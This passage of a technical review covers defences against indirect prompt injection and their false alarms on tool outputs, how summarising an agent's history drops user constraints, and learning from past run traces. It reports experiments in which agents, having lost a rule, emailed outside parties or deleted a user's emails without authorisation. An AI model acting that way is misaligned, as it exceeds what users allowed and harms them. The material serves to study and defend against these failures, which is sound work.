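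On average, *DataFilter* cut the success rate of attacks from over 40% to 2.2% and reduced the protected models' usefulness by 1.0%. PromptArmor, an earlier filter, reduced usefulness by 4.1%. Both averages combine an agent benchmark with a test of general instruction-following, so the loss of usefulness for agents alone could be larger or smaller.

Other designs can also lose data. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a model extract only the data the agent needs, in a fixed format. The model can miss a useful detail for the same reason line selection can. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules and leaves a placeholder for the text it removes. When a passage seems to address the agent, it removes everything from there to the end of the result. If line 300 of the test log triggered that rule by mistake, line 1,430 would be removed too.

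Detectors that reject whole results can do the most damage. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on tool outputs from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench. He produced the outputs by running each task's correct tool calls without a model, so none contained an attack. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks blocked |
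|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |

PIGuard rejected outputs including the message "Password updated." An agent that never receives this confirmation may change the password again or tell the user that the change failed.

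A modest error rate per output blocks many tasks because each task needs several outputs. AgentDojo's tasks need 3.5 on average. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 30.1% per output would affect about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.699³·⁵), which is close to the measured 69.1%. Liu ran no agents and counted a task as blocked if a false alarm removed any output it needed, but some agents might have finished without that output.

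A low rate of false alarms on ordinary writing, such as ProtectAI v2's 0.5% on web pages and 1.2% on emails, does not guarantee a low rate on tool outputs. Developers should therefore test a detector on harmless outputs from their own tools before they install it. They don't have to accept many false alarms to get protection, since the Horizon-Labs detector raised few and caught the largest share of attacks on both agent benchmarks.

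### When it is safe to remove a result

Removing a result is fairly safe if the agent knows it is missing and can fetch the same content again. Anthropic describes clearing as suitable for old results that the agent can fetch again. Its method keeps the record of the call so that the agent knows what it once had.

Keeping the original output available matters because a short substitute may not contain enough to act on. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 60% of questions about how software behaves when it could read the code, and about 9% when it could read only a short summary. The summaries never led to a correct answer on a question the model got wrong with the code. For long outputs, a harness can save the full text to a file and give the agent its location. The agent could then search the saved log for "Error" and find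 line 1,430 in one call.

The agent also needs to know when output has been cut. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents often reported totals from half a table when nothing showed that the rest was missing. A placeholder that gives the number of missing lines prevents this error, and a security filter can also leave one. The agent may still choose not to look at the missing lines, as the unused recall command shows.

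Fetching something again recovers the original only if the source hasn't changed. If the agent has edited a file since reading it, the old copy is out of date and a new read is better. But if the agent installs lxml and runs the tests again, only the first log will contain the old error. Results of actions need even more care, because an agent that has lost a payment's confirmation number can't recover it by repeating the payment. Anthropic's clearing feature lets developers exempt particular tools, and tools that make payments or delete records are good candidates.

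## Tests of summaries that replace an agent's history

In the masking experiments, agents lost old tool results but kept the user's request. Compaction can remove the request too, because a summary replaces the whole history. Agents with large context windows usually score about as well after compaction, since they can read their own files to see what they have done. They are more likely to lose instructions about how to work and what not to do, which often exist only in the conversation. In tests so far, storing those instructions outside the summary has been the most effective remedy.

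### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the procedure in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents:

1. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. Most harnesses set this at 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. At the threshold, the harness asks the model for a summary. OpenCode's prompt asks for the work done, the work in progress, the files involved, the next steps, the main technical decisions, and any requests, constraints or preferences that should persist.
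3. The harness starts a fresh context with the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every conversation), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent works until it reaches the threshold again. The model then writes the next summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since.

The agent loses a detail from the start of a run if any later summary omits it. If each summary keeps a rule with probability 0.9, independently of the other summaries, the rule survives ten summaries with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Three such rules, if independent of one another, all survive with probability about 0.04.

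Long histories also lose proportionally more. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open models summarise histories of different lengths. Summaries averaged 981 tokens for histories of about 2,000 tokens (48% of the original), but only 3,015 tokens for histories of about 98,000 (3%). Asking for more detail made little difference. When gpt-oss-120b summarised the same 96,000-token history ten times, the standard deviation of the summaries' lengths was 69% of their average, so whether a particular detail survives is partly down to chance.

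### Task scores on three long benchmarks

Salle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in OpenCode on tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it gets a program that it can run but not read, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model. The researchers ran each task twice in each setting.

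They first varied the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history 28 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 15 times and Claude Opus 4.6 5 times. At the highest, none of them averaged more than two compactions per run. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both have windows of about a million tokens, and their scores did not clearly change with the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini compacted at most once per run on average, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

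The highest threshold was about 38% of the million-token models' context window. A harness with the usual setting would summarise the history only when it was more than twice that long, and the experiment doesn't show how well these models summarise that much text.

The researchers then kept the threshold at 160,000 tokens and compared five methods. In the default method, the agent's own model writes the summary. The other four each change one thing: the harness clears old tool results, saves the full history to a file, removes the model's earlier reasoning before summarising, or has the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary. The table shows the PaperBench results.

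| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Old tool results cleared | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Full history saved to a file | No clear change | No clear change | About 0.24 |
| Earlier reasoning removed | No clear change | 0.43 | No clear change |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

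None of the alternatives clearly beat the default on any benchmark, and some lowered the GPT models' scores by up to 20 percentage points. Each figure comes from only about six runs, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain. Still, a method that works for one model may not work for another. Haiku's summaries may have suited Opus 4.6 because Anthropic makes both, but the experiment can't confirm this.

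On ProgramBench, neither the compaction threshold nor the method made a clear difference, even for GPT-5.3-Codex. Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are an easy test of compaction because the goal is fixed from the start, no user adds instructions later, and the agent's work is saved in files. If the summary omits which functions the agent wrote, the agent can check the source code.

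### Rules missing from the summaries

ProgramBench also has three rules that the agent can't recover from its files. It must not copy the original program into its submission, use the internet, or base its work on the original instead of writing its own. These rules appear in the user's first message, so after compaction the agent sees them only if the summary repeats them.

Salle and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check whether every summary explicitly stated each rule. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. A person who checked 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with Sonnet. When they disagreed, Sonnet had usually counted a rule as present that the person thought was missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

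The first summary lost about 31% of the rules, and each later summary lost about 7% of those that remained. A constant survival rate of 0.9 would predict 1.95 missing rules by the tenth summary, which is close to the observed figure, but only 0.3 after the first. A rule in a short summary may be easier to carry forward than one in a long history. However, the average combines very different models, and not every run lasted for ten compactions.

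| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

The summarising prompt asked all three models to include constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without the constraints, though perhaps not correctly.

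### An audit of real coding sessions

People often add instructions while working with an agent. Salle and colleagues tested whether summaries keep these instructions, using 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between people and coding agents. Each session included at least one compaction. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that were still in force at that point, then checked whether the next summary conveyed them.

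The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, but losses varied widely by type. They lost 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a warning that the program should display. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. Unlike an instruction to pause for review, a feature is often visible in the code or in the plan for the next step.

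Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the researchers found that only 75.5% of the constraints had survived, but the difference between types was the same. The audit covers one summary per constraint. Many long sessions have several summaries, and the later ones would probably lose some of the constraints that survived the first.

### Why another study found much heavier losses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that on average only 17% of constraints survived compaction. They wrote 15 constraints, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them, and inserted one at a time into the first user message of a long history. They then shortened the histories with eight compaction methods. The table shows how often the constraint survived with some of these methods. The "general" prompt asks for anything helpful, while the "structured" prompt has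 a heading for constraints and preferences.

| Method | Tool-use sessions | Research sessions | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

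The choice of model probably explains much of the gap between 17% and 81%. The 17% is an average over all eight methods, including two that write no summary and keep almost nothing. The methods that use open models average 9%, and the two that use GPT-5.4-mini average 50%. On ProgramBench, with the same harness and prompt, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9% of the rules and those by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83%.

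The two studies also counted different things as constraints. More than a third of the constraints in the audit were feature requirements, which summaries nearly always kept. Wang and colleagues studied only instructions that could be removed without changing the main task. The closest match in the audit is its process instructions and exclusions, and summaries kept about 64% of these.

The histories in Wang and colleagues' main test were hard to summarise because they had about 100,000 tokens, near the limit of what the open models can read, and the constraint was at the very beginning. With histories of 10,000 tokens, the constraint's survival rate in tool-use sessions reached about 90%. Moving the constraint from the first user message to the last raised its survival rate from 36% to 80% for gpt-oss-120b with the structured prompt. The chats were harder still because the researchers had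 built each one from about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might assume that a rule from the first conversation had lapsed, even though the user had said it applied for the rest of the session.

Planting the constraints artificially doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low figure. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in software issues, using the histories of agents that worked on those issues. The best method kept only 28.6% of the constraints, although this test didn't include GPT-5.4-mini.

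The judges applied different standards too. Wang and colleagues told theirs to be strict and to accept a constraint only if the summary still stated it as an instruction. The audit's judge also accepted constraints that the summary clearly implied. Using a different judge changed the audit's result by 5.5 points, so judging probably explains less of the gap than the choice of model does. Neither study varied all these factors together, so exactly how much each contributed is unknown.

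Compacting earlier would give the model shorter histories to summarise, but may not preserve more constraints over a whole session. In tool-use sessions, the survival rate for gpt-oss-120b with the structured prompt was 59% with histories of 50,000 tokens and 36% with histories of 100,000. But the harness would have to compact about twice as often with the shorter histories. If the second summary were no better than the first, a constraint would survive both with probability 0.59² = 0.35, about the same as the 36% for a single summary of the longer history.

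### When agents break the rules they have lost

A missing rule does harm only if the agent later has an opportunity to break it and does so. Chen (2026) created such opportunities in *Governance Decay*. Each simulated session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. After some routine work, the agent was asked to do something that would break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's final tool call.

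With the full history in context, none of the seven models broke a rule in 189 runs. After one compaction, they broke a rule in 30% of runs. When no rule had ever been given, they behaved the same way in 47% of runs. The rate after compaction was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, and 0% for GLM-5.1.

In the runs where Chen checked the summaries, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept (0 of 90 runs), but they broke the rule in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary had dropped it. These include runs with planted text, because outsiders who can place text in an agent's context can influence what a summary omits. A more direct test changed only the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none after the rule was restored to the same summary. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

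GLM-5.1's perfect record in the main test came from its summaries. Chen had three models write summaries for one another, ran each combination 15 times, and recorded how often the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The harness matters too. With the summariser from LangMem, a software library for agent memory, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 70% of 20 runs.

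Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model had no other reason to follow. Violations rose by 50 points for company rules, such as writing emails only in English, but by 6 points for common safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to refuse such disclosures even without being told to. A safety test that covers only common norms could therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

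Every session behind the 30% figure ended with a direct request to break the rule, and the summaries had a tight word limit, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. In a separate test, Chen varied that limit. Cutting it from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised the share of runs in which agents broke the rule from 7% to 28%. But after four rounds of compaction, the violation rate reached 78%.

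Wang and colleagues ran a test in which the user never asked for the forbidden action. Following a reported incident with a real inbox, they asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, with the constraint "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the constraint.

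Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining 13 may have happened because the summary had changed the task as well as omitting the constraint. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

The evidence from less contrived tasks is weaker. Salle and colleagues write that rule-breaking on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why it started. Their timing data support this for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with violations, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in only 1 of their 21 runs with violations. In 15 of those 21, the first violation was of a rule that an earlier summary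 had omitted.

This pattern doesn't prove that the omissions caused the violations, because the GPT models' summaries omit most rules, so most violations would follow an omission even if omissions had no effect. The researchers therefore compared violation rates for omitted and kept rules after each summary, using only runs without an earlier violation. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had omitted (23 of 3,940 cases) and 0.3% of those it had kept (3 of 1,040). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 29% of the omitted constraints that became relevant again (7 of 24) and 19% of those the summary had kept (26 of 137). Both differences are in the expected direction, but both could easily be due to chance.

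These results are compatible with Chen's, because losing a rule matters a great deal when the next request conflicts with it, but such conflicts may be uncommon. In the audit, half of the omitted constraints never became relevant again. A constraint about deleting records might apply only once in a session, but breaking it that once could do serious damage.

### Storing constraints outside the summary

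The easiest remedy to try is a better summarising prompt. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses. More constraints survived in the chats, but most were still lost. Survival rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B.

They got much better results by keeping constraints in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction meant to last. If it does, the harness adds the instruction to the list, which it attaches to the end of every summary. Between 90% and 95% of the planted constraints reached the list, depending on the type of session. When gpt-oss-120b had to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that didn't, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% when it had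 only the summary.

Part of the benefit comes from the list's position. gpt-oss-120b chose correctly 96% of the time when given a summary followed by the list, compared with 65% when given the full tool-use history with the constraint at the start.

Chen tested a similar method, constraint pinning, which puts the exact text of the rule back into the context after each compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. It didn't make the agents too cautious, either. In a separate test, they completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, with the pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the full history.

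Pinning works only for constraints that the harness has identified. Wang and colleagues provide the better evidence on how reliably a model can identify them, but their main test measures how many constraints the small model catches, not how often it stores an instruction meant for one task only. Their procedure also has no step for removing constraints, so if a user forbids deletions and later approves them, the list could still contain the ban.

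A simpler option for rules that developers know in advance is to put them in the system prompt, which many harnesses leave unchanged during compaction. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no increase in violations, but violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was a standing instruction from the user. A user's later instructions can't easily go into the system prompt, so they still need a list.

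In the customer export, a stored constraint would remind the agent to delete the old records only after the service had copied them all. The constraint wouldn't include the number copied, but it would give the agent a reason to check.

### Keeping the full history on disk

Saving the history to a file preserves everything, including facts nobody thought to list. The summary gives the file's location so the agent can search it later. Salle and colleagues found that this didn't improve task scores for any model, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it on PaperBench. They don't suggest a specific cause for the drop.

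A saved history helps an agent only if the agent opens it. When Yang and colleagues gave an agent a command to restore masked tool results, the agent never used it. A saved history protects facts better than constraints, because an agent that has lost a fact may notice when it needs it, for example when it has no job number to query, while an agent that has lost a prohibition can proceed without noticing. The history would also help a person who later has to find out what went wrong.

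### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A model writes a summary before it is clear what the agent will need next. In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps working from the full history, usually for two to four steps, while a copy of the model writes the summary. Those steps show some of what the agent needs, so a judge checks whether the summary contains the facts that the agent used in them and supports the same plan. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

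One of their examples shows an error this can catch. A user wanted an agent to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. The summary told the agent to remove the function everywhere. An agent working from the full history would leave the second file alone and start testing, so its actions would visibly conflict with the summary. Once an agent has only the faulty summary, it acts on the error, and its actions no longer reveal it.

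Chen and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B on SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Success rates rose by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and threshold. The largest gain was from 22.0% to 30.8%, for Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Verified. Runs also took 11% to 40% less time because the agent didn't have to wait for the summary. Without the judge, runs were faster but success rates barely changed, so the gain in success rates came from the judge's check. Most of that gain remained even with judges of 2 or 3 billion parameters.

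The benefit may be smaller in other settings. On SWE-bench Verified, the system compacted the history at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so each run depended on many summaries. Salle and colleagues used thresholds at least 20 times higher, and compaction hardly affected the scores of their million-token models.

The check also covers only the next few steps. On BrowseComp, 97% of the errors that affected the agent's behaviour appeared in the first step after compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, 88% appeared within three steps. The system can't repair errors that appear after it has adopted the summary. For example, a constraint about deleting records may not matter until an hour later. If the agent spends its next three steps formatting a report, a summary that omits the constraint looks adequate. A harness could cover such constraints by combining this check with a separate list, but Chen and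 colleagues did not test that.

### Summarising in blocks

Another way to keep more of the history is to divide it into blocks and have the model summarise them in parallel, as Cim and colleagues do. The model can read everything before a block but summarises only that block. The harness then joins the summaries in order. Since a model tends to write summaries of similar length whatever the input, more blocks produce more text. With gpt-oss-120b and a prompt for detailed summaries, a single summary was about 3% as long as a 96,000-token history, while the joined summaries of 4,000-token blocks were about 25% as long.

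On questions about documents and long conversations, accuracy improved as the blocks got smaller. However, the method's longer summary fills the context sooner, so the harness has to compact again earlier. The method also didn't reliably save time. On one set of questions, whole runs with Llama 3.3 70B were up to 1.4 times as fast, but runs with gpt-oss-20B were slower at every block size.

Cim and colleagues did not test constraints. Smaller blocks might help preserve them too, since Wang and colleagues found that far more constraints survived when the history was short. But a one-line prohibition in a 4,000-token block still survives only if the model includes it in the summary, and then includes it again at the next compaction.

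## Experiments on learning from records of past runs

Compaction determines what an agent remembers within a run. A harness can also keep scores, summaries or full execution traces from finished runs to improve later ones. The best form seems to depend on the decision. Counts and averages contain everything an agent needs to choose between a few fixed options, and an older model may have explored better with them than with the raw history. In one experiment, full traces were far more useful than summaries for working out why an agent failed, but in another, adding traces to a score made almost no difference.

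### A choice between five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave language models a bandit problem in plain text. The model presses one of five buttons per round, usually for 100 rounds, and each prompt contains the results so far. One button pays out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, but the model isn't told which is which. A good player tries every button often enough to identify the best one, then mostly presses that.

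The researchers tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts. Some prompts listed every round, while others gave only the number of presses and the average payout for each button. Some also included a hint to explore or an instruction to reason step by step.

The most common failure was abandoning the best button early. Suppose the best button gives no reward on its first two presses, while another gives a reward both times. A model that always picks the button with the highest average reward so far may never return to the best one and see the results that would correct its mistake. The table shows how often this happened.

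| Player | Rounds | Runs | Never pressed the best button in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw history | 100 | 10 | 50% |
| GPT-4, summary | 100 | 10 | 60% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint and reasoning | 100 | 10 | 0% |
| GPT-4, raw history, hint and reasoning | 200 | 40 | 12% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint and reasoning | 200 | 40 | 3% |
| Always picks the highest average | 100 | 1,000 | 48% |
| UCB, a standard bandit algorithm | 100 | 1,000 | 2% |

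Only GPT-4 with a summary, a hint and step-by-step reasoning explored well. A few other combinations did not abandon the best button early, but they pressed all the buttons about equally often and so used little of what they had learned. The summary did not help by itself. Even the successful combination needed a reminder at the end of each prompt to reason, and without it GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 3 of 10 runs.

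The direct comparison of raw and summarised history is less decisive than the headline result. The percentages correspond to 5 failures in 40 runs with raw history and 1 in 40 with the summary, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The median reward was also higher with raw history, at 0.65 compared with 0.54 with the summary, on a scale from 0 (never pressing the best button) to 1 (always pressing it). GPT-4 explored more with the summary, pressing its least-used button about 12 times in 200 rounds, compared with about 4 times with raw history. The extra exploration reduced its reward somewhat over 200 rounds. In a much longer run, abandoning the best button would reduce reward more, because the loss continues in every round.

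The summary loses nothing relevant here because each button's chance of giving a reward stays fixed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that it might help partly because it spares the model some arithmetic. That advantage may have shrunk since 2023 because a current agent can count the results with a short program. The researchers also point out that averages are less useful when there are so many options that the agent tries each only a few times. Someone then has to decide which results to group together, which is much harder than computing five averages.

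### One agent improves another's harness

An agent that has to repair something faces a different decision. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had a coding agent, the proposer, rewrite the harness of another model. The proposer was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The search repeats four steps:

1. The proposer looks through files from earlier attempts.
2. It writes one or more new harnesses.
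3. A program runs each new harness on a set of practice tasks.
4. The program saves the harness's code, scores and execution traces in a new folder.

The researchers tested which records matter on a text classification problem. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to predict, for example, the criminal charge in a legal case or the disease behind a list of symptoms. It received labelled examples one at a time, and the harness selected which to store and show it later. In every condition, the proposer could read the code and scores of earlier harnesses. In one, it also received summaries written by a language model, and in another it could read the traces. The table includes a baseline of proposals that don't build on one another.

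| What the proposer had | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median harness found using traces beat the best one found using summaries. Searches that used only scores or summaries did no better than independent proposals, so the proposer apparently learned very little from those records.

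The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because Lee and colleagues took each median over the harnesses within a search, not over repeated searches. Later harnesses build on earlier ones, so one good early idea can raise most of the scores that follow. Forty related harnesses are therefore much weaker evidence than forty separate searches. The accuracies in the table are also from the practice tasks. On separate test data, the harness selected from the main search scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one.

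The proposer searches these files with ordinary commands rather than reading them all, because a single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens, far more than a context window can hold. In a ten-round search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, it opened a median of 82 files per round. About 40% were traces, 41% were code and only 6% were scores or summaries of scores.

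### What the traces helped to locate

The log of the TerminalBench-2 search shows how the proposer used this detail. The starting harness completed 64.4% of tasks. In the first round, the proposer found that fragments of an internal marker were leaking into the text the agent read, apparently causing the agent to get stuck. The proposer removed the fragments but also rewrote the prompt, and the score fell to 58.9%. In the second round, it kept the new prompt and changed how the agent confirmed that it had finished, and the score fell to 57.8%.

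The scores alone did little to show which change was to blame. By the third round, the proposer had concluded that the new prompt was the problem, because its cleanup instructions led the agent to delete files the task still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the fix for the markers. The score recovered to 63.3%, which supports this diagnosis, although it was still slightly below the starting score.

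Traces also revealed a loop in the harness. When the agent declared a task finished, the harness gave it a checklist. If the agent then ran a command to check its work, the harness discarded the declaration and later presented the checklist again. In one task, agents spent 30 to 60 steps in this loop after effectively solving the problem. A score would show only that the run failed, and a summary could easily reduce those steps to "the agent verified its work".

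Finding a plausible cause did not guarantee a successful repair. In the fourth round, the proposer removed the lines responsible for the loop, but performance still fell. The best harness came in the seventh round, when the proposer left the existing procedure alone and added a list of available files, programming languages and tools to the first prompt. The final harness completed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it was based on. That gap is less than two tasks out of 89, and the researchers used the same tasks for the search and the final test.

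### Why MoMHa is not a replication

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) extends this approach to optimise accuracy, safety and token use together. The paper reports almost the same pattern for text classification: the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 57.0% with full traces.

These figures don't look like an independent result. Two are within 0.3 points of the best accuracies in *Meta-Harness*, and the third equals its median for summaries. They also conflict with MoMHa's own results on what it describes as the same classification tasks. In those results, its harness averaged 73.0% across twelve models, and one version reached 86.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used in the search. The table may repeat or adapt the earlier paper's figures, so it shouldn't count as a replication until the researchers explain the mismatch.

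In a separate experiment in the same paper, Mukherjee and Tanjim replaced the traces with a single score combining accuracy, safety and token use, and got a very different result. Average accuracy across 17 sets of tasks was 63.9% with the score and 64.1% with traces. On the seven main tests of ability, the two versions tied at 53.9%. Traces raised the average on three safety tests from 75.4% to 78.1%, mainly because of one test about requests that could endanger a user's physical health.

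The difference may be small because the proposer had less to discover from the traces. Its instructions already listed useful strategies for each type of task and common failures from earlier searches. The researchers didn't measure the score without this advice, which would have shown whether the advice was a substitute for traces.

### Better tools from old traces

Traces can also help developers improve a tool that many agents share. Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 read past runs and edit the tools' descriptions and code. The agents using the tools stayed the same. In one telecom example, a tool reported how much data a customer had used and their plan's limit. An improved version could also return the amount remaining, so the agent wouldn't have to calculate it.

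The researchers tested the edits on simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They collected five runs per training task for the editor to learn from, then ran the original and edited tools 30 times on each held-out task. To check whether a gain could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the labels "original" and "edited" within each task and compared the real gap with the gaps after shuffling. Most studies of harness improvement have much weaker safeguards against lucky runs.

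The success rate on telecom tasks rose by 7.25 percentage points, the only statistically significant gain. Airline tasks improved by about 7 points, which could be due to chance. In retail, every method of editing the tools lowered the score, though none of the drops was significant. Even for telecom, the 30 runs show only that this particular set of edits helped on these tasks, not how much the results would vary if the editor started again and made different edits.

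Both the tools' descriptions and the feedback they returned seemed to matter. When the editor could change only the descriptions, it did substantially worse in the airline and telecom tasks. Its inability to change the tools' code may not explain the whole difference, because this version also had no traces in its initial prompt, though it could still open them as files.

### Robots with little feedback

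*EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated robots that navigate rooms or handle objects. The robot receives feedback on whether each action was valid and, at the end, whether it succeeded, but not on which earlier decision caused a failure. An optimiser reads the traces and revises the harness over ten rounds. For example, after a blocked movement, a revised harness cancels the rest of the plan, avoids the same direction and replans from the latest image.

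With Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate on held-out navigation tasks rose from 66.0% to 75.3%, and on manipulation tasks from 26.4% to 39.4%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 30 held-out episodes for each of five kinds of navigation task, so the navigation gain is about 14 episodes out of 150.

The reported score is also the best that any round achieved on the held-out episodes, which makes it too optimistic. If ten equally good harnesses each succeeded in about two thirds of 30 independent episodes, the best of them would beat their average by about 13 points through luck. Repeated runs of the same episodes probably vary less than that, but choosing the best round could still explain much of the navigation gain. A fair test would be to pick the harness using the practice episodes, then score it once on the held-out ones.

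The paper also includes harnesses that Claude Opus 5 rewrote in one attempt from the original code and some example tasks, without traces. These scored 67.7% in navigation and 27.8% in manipulation. Averaged over the practice and held-out halves, the original harness scored about 60% and 25%, and the trace-based ones 71% and 42%. Traces therefore seem to have helped much more with manipulation than with navigation, although the trace-based method also benefited from having ten attempts and reporting its best scores.

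### Lessons that agents write for themselves

An agent can also keep a written lesson from a failed run. Reflexion, a method from 2023, has the agent describe what went wrong and includes that description in the prompt for its next attempt. Later systems keep a growing collection of lessons. One of these, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), adds and edits separate entries because a model that repeatedly rewrites its whole memory can suddenly shorten it and lose most of the detail.

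Showing a model the original examples can work as well as giving it written lessons drawn from them. In the classification tests in *Meta-Harness*, ACE scored 40.9%, while showing the model all the labelled examples scored 40.8% and added about a quarter as many tokens as ACE. The most accurate harness the search found also kept the original examples. For each new case, it showed the model one relevant example per label, along with pairs of similar examples that had different labels. It scored 48.6%, probably because it selected useful examples for each case instead of relying on lessons written in advance.

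A lesson that helps in one situation can do harm in another. In *EMHO*, one revised harness made the robot move sideways before continuing if its way was blocked or it had repeated an approach. This helped with simple navigation, but in a longer task the rule kept triggering and sent the robot into nearby obstacles. An extended version of the method compares the episodes that a new rule improved with those it made worse, then tries to limit the rule to cases where it helps. Here it restricted the sideways move to cases with evidence of a blockage.

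Stored advice may stop an agent from looking for a better strategy. When Mukherjee and Tanjim removed the task-specific advice from their proposer's instructions, its combined score for accuracy, safety and token use fell by 6% on database queries but rose by 20% on requests that could endanger a user's health. On the health requests, the proposer had settled on one of the suggested strategies, but without the advice it found a more cautious one that worked better. They repeated the search on only these two sets of tasks, so the results show that advice can lead a search to a worse strategy, but not how often this happens.

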